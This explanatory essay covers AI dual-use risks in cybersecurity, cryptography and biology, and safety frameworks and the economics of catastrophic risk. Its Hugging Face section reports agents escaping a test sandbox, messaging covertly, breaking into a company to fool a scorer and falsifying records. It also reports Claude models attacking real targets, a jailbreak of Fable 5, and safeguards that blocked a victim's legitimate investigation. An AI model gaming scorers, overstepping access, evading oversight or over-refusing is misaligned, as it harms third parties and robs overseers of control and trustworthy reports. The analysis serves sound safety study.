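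A head start of three months would remove the danger in this example. Glasswing relies on this reasoning, and Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how long the slow steps take. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about a month. Meanwhile, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The figures below cover only the flaws in those projects that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity.

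| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that nobody had checked before they were reported, because some maintainers asked for the raw reports. Only about one in seven had a patch. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it thought its count missed some patches released without an announcement. But it conceded that it was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that average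 presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

Companies repairing their own code did better because they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model. AI can also speed up the work after an attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

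In the long run the balance may favour defenders, because a repaired flaw generally stays repaired and developers can scan new code before releasing it. The near term is more worrying. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They called this period "the defenders' window", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A hospital that can't install patches quickly gains little from this window. A published patch may even put it at greater risk, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

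### Weaknesses in the mathematics

The timing problem is worse in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Programmers can correct the code if they have implemented a sound method badly, but if the method itself is weak, everyone who relies on it has to move to another.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but would need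 keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners. When it published the result, it notified the public mailing list of NIST, which runs the competition. No deployed system used HAWK, so there was nobody to attack. Reviewers try to break candidate methods so that the world doesn't come to depend on a weak one, so finding this attack was itself a benefit. If a model with the same skill had found it ten years after HAWK was adopted, the result could have been a disaster.

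The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that AI could hardly have become good at cryptanalysis at a better time, because the world is replacing its old cryptographic methods and can still choose among the new ones. Checking the results is a bottleneck here too. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers keys, but another result was much harder to check. Mythos Preview sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by 200 to 800 times. The model found this improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

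On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards.

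Three days earlier, US agencies had described the discoveries in somewhat conflicting terms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called them "a significant threat" in a notice of its own, while three agencies including the NSA said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate without knowing the algorithm.

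With HAWK, Anthropic could publish everything and let the designers respond. In December the companies tried to separate benefit from harm by restricting who knew about the weaknesses while everyone moved to safer methods. They now intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery, and the companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

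### The same test in biology

The best-known demonstration in this field predates ChatGPT. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes an experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked at a drug-discovery company. Their software proposed new molecules and normally avoided those it predicted to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they had it seek toxicity instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates that met their threshold, including known nerve agents. The team made none of them, and a predicted molecule is a long way from a weapon. But the experiment supports the strong form well, because software must be able to recognise poisons to steer chemists away from them.

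OpenAI extended the point to general-purpose models in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It argued that abilities such as reasoning about biological data and guiding laboratory experiments could speed up the search for medicines and also help people with little expertise recreate biological threats. It expected its upcoming models to reach the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

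A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported a test with a harmless kind of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. They outperformed specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, but Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

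Frontier models have begun to show benefits in biology, though none of this work has yet cured a patient. Anthropic's scientists used Mythos 5 to speed up some parts of drug design about tenfold, and obtained strong candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialised models. Laboratory tests gave evidence that the proteins attached to five targets. Attaching to a target is often the first thing a drug has to do.

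### Whether models help beginners

Controlled studies can measure how much a model's dangerous capabilities help people without training. Musheno describes one study in which non-experts used either a frontier model or the internet alone to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one. The difference in success rates depends on how well the internet group did. If 10% of that group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the model group did, not 47%. If half the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the model group would have.

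Another trial tested 153 participants in a physical laboratory instead of on written work, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether participants completed a multistage task. The two results are compatible, because a beginner can get a clear explanation of a step from a model and still kill the cells when trying it. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and a study of that size can miss a moderate effect, especially when few people in any group finish. The result is reassuring about beginners using those models, but it provides little evidence about beginners using the models of late 2026.

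Newer tests show improvement on written tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's technical report on that model, participants in a trial on virology protocols made an average of 4.3 critical errors when using the model, compared with 6.6 when using Opus 4.6. Experts who probed the model typically rated its help at 2 out of 4, and none gave it the highest rating. According to the summary, the model also overcomplicated its plans and judged feasibility poorly.

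People who already have a laboratory could gain more. In 2026 researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. As Musheno points out, this took experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. The result therefore suggests that AI can strengthen a capable team, whatever its aims, but it is weak evidence that a beginner could soon do something similar.

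Some people also appear to try to misuse the models. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts for activity that could support the development of biological weapons. Because the report says only "could support", some of the users may have been legitimate researchers, which is the usual difficulty with dual-use requests.

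### Why biological defence is slower

Attackers move more slowly in biology than in computing because they need materials, equipment and practice, but defenders move even more slowly. A software company can send a patch to a billion devices overnight, while a vaccine must be designed, tested, manufactured and given to each person. Regulators can speed up approval in an emergency, but the body still takes the same time to respond to a vaccine.

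Defenders also cannot scan the human body for weaknesses to every possible pathogen and repair them in advance, the way a software company can scan and patch its own code. A head start with a frontier model is therefore less useful to a vaccine developer than to a software company, unless the vaccine developer can use it to build broad defences or faster factories before an attack.

The best place to separate good uses from bad may be outside the model. Someone who wants to turn a digital design into a living organism has to obtain genetic material, and the companies that sell it can check orders and customers. Even someone with a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards, would still have to get past a supplier that checks orders. The US health department has a framework for such checks, but an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later, Musheno found.

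### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Safeguards and access rules leave the dangerous ability in the weights. Filtering the training data tests the strong form more directly, because a model that never reads certain material may never acquire the ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, while their unrelated abilities showed no decline. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, far more than models that had only learned to refuse.

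That refutes the strong form as a universal claim. A model can be competent at many things without knowing much about dangerous pathogens, and a company that says including such knowledge was unavoidable has to explain why it couldn't filter it out. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in a prompt, so connecting them to a search engine might restore much of what filtering had removed.

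Filtering also removes knowledge that defenders need. The phrase "unrelated abilities" does not cover related ones, and a scientist developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus needs a model that knows about dangerous viruses. A company could train a second, unfiltered model for such scientists, but it would then have to guard that model.

The method works better for facts than for skills. Removing every document about hacking might not stop a model that programs very well from working out how a program fails, and Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general coding skill. The gene-therapy test also supports this, since Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the models for that task. If models continue to improve at reasoning, they will depend less on having read the answer, and the strong form will become harder to avoid.

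### Marginal risk and the choice of a baseline

A dangerous capability may add little danger if attackers already have it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what the same person could do with existing tools. Musheno pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, expertise, equipment or materials, and AI can add some of the missing ones. An explanation of uranium enrichment does not supply uranium, so the same model might be useless to a beginner but valuable to a state with a nuclear industry.

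A dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 concerned marginal risk. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon bypassed those safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Their report led to the government's export-control order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responded that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Claude model. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

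If those tests were right, the bypass had given attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back on sale, but it made the right comparison. A safeguard's failure adds little risk if attackers can already get the same capability another way.

Marginal risk is difficult to assess because it depends on the baseline. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the model before it. Each can truthfully say that it added only a little, but together they have multiplied the chance by about 2.6. A fixed baseline captures this total increase. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for help with known biological and chemical threats, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. But a fixed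 baseline can't show whether withholding one more model would make anyone safer. A company needs to compare its model with both a fixed baseline and the previous model, and it will be tempted to publish whichever comparison is more flattering.

### Thresholds, vetted access and weaker answers

Companies try to put the weak form into practice through safety frameworks, published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR counted twelve such policies in December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. The four companies at the centre of the three-part argument did so differently:

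- OpenAI had a "High" level, which required strong safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, which required them even during development.
- Anthropic set one threshold at significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction, and a higher one at substantially boosting a moderately resourced state programme.
- Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for AI research and for models that act against their developers' intentions.
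- xAI used numerical thresholds more than most, and covered both malicious use and loss of control.

Some of these policies have changed since. Anthropic, for instance, dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026.

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer usually restricts the release rather than abandoning the model. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity but that it would still release the model broadly soon. Only trusted testers would at first receive the model's most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

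Anthropic has widened access in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 organisations would join the first 50 or so. A week later the company released Fable 5 to the public and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Glasswing a differential access programme, meaning that some users get the capability before or instead of others.

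Fable 5 also handles some requests differently from others. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When they detect any of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Participants in an outside bug-bounty programme, which pays people to find faults, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short first attempt.

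This is fairly strong evidence for the weak form. Two products with the same weights can present very different dangers to the public. The strong form still matters because the weights behind Fable 5 have all of Mythos 5's capabilities, and a thief who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

Many harmless requests look like harmful ones, so separating the two also blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it blocks more of them for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. After the Amazon report, the company trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more ordinary programming.

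The number of innocent requests a company has to block is a rough measure of how far the two uses overlap given its current tools, and that overlap can change. In September 2026 Anthropic said that improved safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Those cuts are good news if the classifiers have become better at telling dangerous requests from innocent ones, but less welcome if the company accepted more risk after customers complained. To distinguish the two, one would also need to know how many dangerous requests now get through.

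Vetted access also distributes the benefits unevenly. A large bank can pass an AI company's checks and employ people to act on what the model finds. A volunteer who maintains a widely used code library, or a small hospital with one technician, may never apply. Attackers will look for the weakest defenders, so a programme that doesn't protect them first leaves much of the danger in place.

### What the written frameworks commit companies to

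In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in twelve frontier safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have scored higher without inventing new practices.

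The scores measure whether companies have made written commitments, not the quality of those commitments or what the companies do. A company might take excellent precautions and describe them badly, or take poor ones and describe them well. The researchers also acknowledge that aviation is a demanding standard for such a young industry. But several of the gaps affect efforts to separate benefit from harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often using words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Without a defined limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether a classifier that stops 99% of attempts is good enough.

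Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. The policies often used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A court would have very little to enforce if a company had promised only to "consider" a precaution.

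## Catastrophic risks that are not misuse

Some of the AI companies' gravest warnings concern harm that no user intends, or harm that a respectable user causes by using a model just as its maker expected. The phrase "dual use" instead suggests a tool that does harm when the wrong person has it, so the obvious remedy is to be more careful about who gets it. Vetted access and filters for dangerous requests both follow this reasoning.

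| Case | Who wants the harmful result? | How well "dual use" fits |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | The user | Well |
| AI agents attack targets that nobody gave them | No person | Poorly |
| A government lawfully uses AI to watch its whole population | The user, who considers it a benefit | Partly |
| A firm automates its work and its staff lose their jobs | Usually nobody, though the firm accepts it | Poorly |

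The criminal is the standard example of misuse, because the result depends on who is asking.

An agent is an AI model that can take many steps by itself, such as running programs and acting on the results. If agents attack a target that nobody gave them, a user with better intentions would not have prevented the attack, because the user never wanted it.

Surveillance is harder to classify. The ability to search millions of records is dual-use in the ordinary sense, because it can help catch a fraudster or track every dissident. But when a government watches everyone, the benefit can't be separated from the harm, because what officials gain is itself the harm to the public. Automation has a single use with two effects, since a firm that automates its bookkeeping both lowers its costs and puts its bookkeepers out of work.

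The companies worry about surveillance and unemployment partly because these could leave a government or a company with power that nobody can take back. Neither necessarily kills anyone, so they are not catastrophic in the way an engineered pandemic is.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The main example of agents attacking targets nobody gave them is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure their full ability, it used fewer safeguards than its products for customers have. The agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

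Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The damage was limited, but Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack until July 20, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

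Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In less than a week the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

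The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they inferred from a published paper that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. According to Wijk and colleagues, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

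In the reasoning they wrote as they worked, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission. Others refused to join, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

OpenAI identified four contributing patterns: cheating to earn a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Its training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which can include breaking into the place where the answer is stored.

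Whether this was a loss of control depends on how strictly one defines the term. Booth reports that observers consider it the first real-world case. The agents started from a goal OpenAI had given them, to pass a test, and people eventually stopped them. However, some agents went beyond that goal and gathered access and credentials for the group, even when this didn't help with their own task. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. It seems fair to call this a small, temporary loss of control, with no sign of a larger plan.

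The investigation is strong evidence about what happened that week but weaker evidence about anything else. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model, and they had so much text to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained entries that an agent had falsified, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. The agreed scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

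### What the companies concluded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* recounts that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem. OpenAI later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning ways of working that their developers did not intend. Treating the attack as misalignment means that developers have to find out why the models kept trying to get past security measures, as well as strengthen those measures.

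OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. It admitted that an internal team had seen early signs in late May. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By late September the company had notified dozens of outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026).

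The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic later found a fourth case in a batch of records that the first search had missed.

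Anthropic considered its three original cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the internet open. This is a reasonable defence of a model that attacks a real company it believes is fictional.

That defence is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated cases.

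In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that more capable agents with the same misalignment as those in OpenAI's incident could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over computers across the whole internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. This is one of his two main reasons for wanting AI development to slow down.

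Amodei compares the agents to a "fanatically devoted collective", which is slightly exaggerated, since some refused to take part and others got in each other's way. His forecast also assumes that capabilities will grow faster than companies can correct the behaviour. He gives no calculation for the dates, but his general point is sound. The damage was small largely because of where the agents went and what they were looking for, neither of which OpenAI had chosen.

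Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a more lasting loss of control, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks without any human operator (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Nothing in the Hugging Face attack came close to this. For this to happen, someone would also have to sell computing power to such agents, knowingly or not.

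### Power that nobody can take back

In the surveillance case, the AI works as intended and its user obeys the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points to a gap in American privacy law that lets government agencies buy data people have shared with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk. The gap is older than modern AI, but until now a shortage of staff has limited what agencies could do with the data. An agency would need 8.5 million full-time employees to spend an hour a week on each of 340 million Americans. AI could do much of that work at a cost a government might pay.

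Governments that want to crush their opponents have been restrained by their need for soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom may refuse or talk to a journalist. Amodei warns that a fully automated army of drones could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to. This makes AI different from most earlier weapons, which made soldiers more capable but still required them.

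He extends the warning to companies, citing the East India Company as a firm that took on some of the powers of a state. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to "either governments or companies". He heads one such company, so this admission goes against his own interest. One check he recommends is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold itself to its mission. A court would be a stronger check because a company cannot redesign it.

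Job losses can add to this concentration of power. Axios quotes Amodei's prediction that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. "Disrupt" could mean anything from new duties to dismissal. If many people lost their jobs permanently, they would also lose the ability to strike, which has often been ordinary citizens' best way to pressure a government or an employer. Amodei says Anthropic encourages customers to do more with their existing staff, but a customer who buys a model to cut its payroll is not misusing it.

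### What follows for remedies

Checking customers is a sensible answer to misuse, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, where the user was OpenAI itself, using its own computers to test how dangerous its models were. Rules that apply when a company releases a model can also come too late, because a model can cause harm during testing before release. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames.

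Companies therefore have to start guarding against loss of control during their own training and testing. Remedies include isolating agents, monitoring them and giving someone the authority to stop them. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents, so developers also have to change what models try to do. OpenAI now trains its models to say that a task is impossible instead of looking for ever riskier ways to finish it.

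Another common proposal is to give the good side the most powerful AI. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips and denies them to adversaries. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, the government of a leading democracy would have a similar advantage over its own citizens. AI agents that escaped from a democracy's datacentre would also be as dangerous as agents that escaped from anywhere else.

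Amodei recognises the danger of abuse and would require coalition members to reject AI-powered repression. He also proposes banning fully autonomous weapons within the United States, closing the gap in privacy law, and letting judges or a legal panel switch autonomous weapons off. Because these measures limit the good side, they imply that choosing the right side is not enough to prevent abuse.

The remedies for loss of control and for abuse of power can also conflict. A perfectly obedient AI system would never attack a target its operator hadn't chosen, but it would also carry out a dictator's orders. A system that refuses unlawful orders is safer under a dictator, but only if it is good at judging which orders are unlawful. Amodei suggests training such systems to answer to legitimate authorities, such as courts and legislatures. That works while everyone agrees which authorities are legitimate,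 but the two sides in a coup disagree about that.

None of this helps someone who has lost a job to a safe and obedient model. For job losses, Amodei proposes measures such as tax incentives for keeping staff, insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and, if the losses prove permanent, long-term income support.

### Whether "dual use" still applies

A defender of the term "dual use" can reply that it always covered more than how people choose to use a tool. The capability that makes an agent useful also makes losing control of it dangerous. OpenAI's technical report supports this, noting that persistence is crucial for solving complex problems but can amplify misalignment. Agents that share discoveries also finish legitimate work sooner. OpenAI expects attackers to copy the method and deliberately launch groups of agents, which would be ordinary misuse.

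This reply is right about how much damage an agent could do, but less convincing about how likely the agent is to do it, which also depends on its training and instructions. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside its task. Someone defending hospital systems may need the same hacking skill as a criminal, but no honest customer needs an agent that attacks strangers. Companies can try to remove that tendency without giving up the benefit, so loss of control is, at least in principle, less of a dilemma than misuse.

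Making each agent a hundred times less likely to break out may still not be enough. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each with an independent one-in-100 chance of breaking out. At least one almost certainly will. If the company cuts each agent's chance to one in 10,000, the probability that at least one breaks out is still about 63%. One may be enough, since a single agent set up the main message board that OpenAI's agents used.

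Defenders of frontier AI also argue that AI can protect people against AI. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and to reconstruct it afterwards. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which uses AI to read other models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight, and no monitors had been running on the test.

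Defenders also need access to defensive AI. Hugging Face tried to analyse the loss-of-control attack with leading commercial models, but safeguards meant to prevent misuse blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own computers.

AI offers less protection against a government that abuses its power. Amodei would give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That could help a defendant answer the charges, but it would not stop the government from watching everyone else.

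## Weighing the benefits against a chance of catastrophe

A company that accepts all three claims still has to decide how large a chance of extinction its benefits could justify. To use the inequality given earlier, it has to measure a richer life and the loss of every life on the same scale. Economists do this by looking at how much money people will give up to avoid a small risk of death, which indicates how much they value being alive compared with being better off.

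Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024. He wanted to know which assumptions determine whether to shut AI down, not to settle the question himself. One of the most important was how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

### Diminishing returns to consumption

A thousand dollars can keep a poor family in its home, but a millionaire would barely notice it. Economists describe this with utility, a measure of how good someone's life is, which rises more and more slowly as the person consumes more. In rich countries, AI-driven growth would add comforts to lives that are already fairly comfortable, while extinction would end those lives.

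Jones uses a standard formula for the utility of living for a year:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here *c* is consumption per person, scaled so that today's American average is 1. The risk-aversion parameter γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if γ is 1, and quarters it if γ is 2. When γ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use *ū* + ln *c* instead, where ln is the natural logarithm. The constant *ū* sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, with death counting as zero.

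To find *ū*, Jones starts from a typical American figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. A year of present life is therefore worth 6 units, so *ū* is 6 in the logarithmic case and 7 when γ is 2.

If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which stays below 7 however rich people become. The average American already has a utility of 6.

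### A simplified gamble

The following one-off gamble is an illustration with Jones's numbers, not a result from his paper. Suppose AI either multiplies everyone's consumption by ten, immediately and permanently, or kills everyone. If people refuse the gamble, their lives stay as they are. Write *p* for the probability of extinction. Accepting is better on average if

(1 − *p*) × *u*(10) > *u*(1), which means *p* < 1 − *u*(1)/*u*(10).

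With logarithmic utility, *u*(10) is 6 + ln 10, or about 8.3, so the highest acceptable risk is ln 10/(6 + ln 10), about 28%. When γ is 2, *u*(10) is 6.9, so the highest acceptable risk is 0.9/6.9, about 13%. The same calculation works for other gains.

| AI multiplies consumption by | γ = 1 (logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% | 8% |
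| Any amount, without limit | Anything short of certainty | 14% | 8% |

With γ at 2 or 3, a company gains almost nothing by promising a hundredfold increase instead of a tenfold one. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), great enough wealth would justify nearly any risk. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature concentrates on values of γ above 1. Readers who reject logarithmic utility can still accept his method.

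### Jones's own models

In the simpler of his two models, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society should keep running it until a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption, up from 6 at the start, because 10 is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, but they face a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, people become protective of their lives much sooner, so society stops after four and a half years. By then, people are 57% richer if they survive, and the total risk they have run is 4%.

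If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5 and society should never start, whichever value of γ it uses. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. They differ by far less than experts' estimates do, yet moving from the lower figure to the higher one changes the recommendation from using AI for 40 years to never using it.

His other model is closer to the one-off gamble because the extinction risk comes all at once. But consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI, and AI's wealth arrives through 10% growth instead of overnight. The highest acceptable risk in this model is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with γ at 2 and 1.9% with γ at 3.

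The limit when γ is 2 is well below the illustration's 13%, largely because people would have become richer anyway. Ordinary growth of 2% a year multiplies consumption by about 2.7 in 50 years, which by Jones's formula gives seven-tenths of the benefit of a tenfold increase. A company exaggerates the benefit of taking the risk if it compares a future of abundance with life today instead of with future life without frontier AI.

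### Cures and future generations

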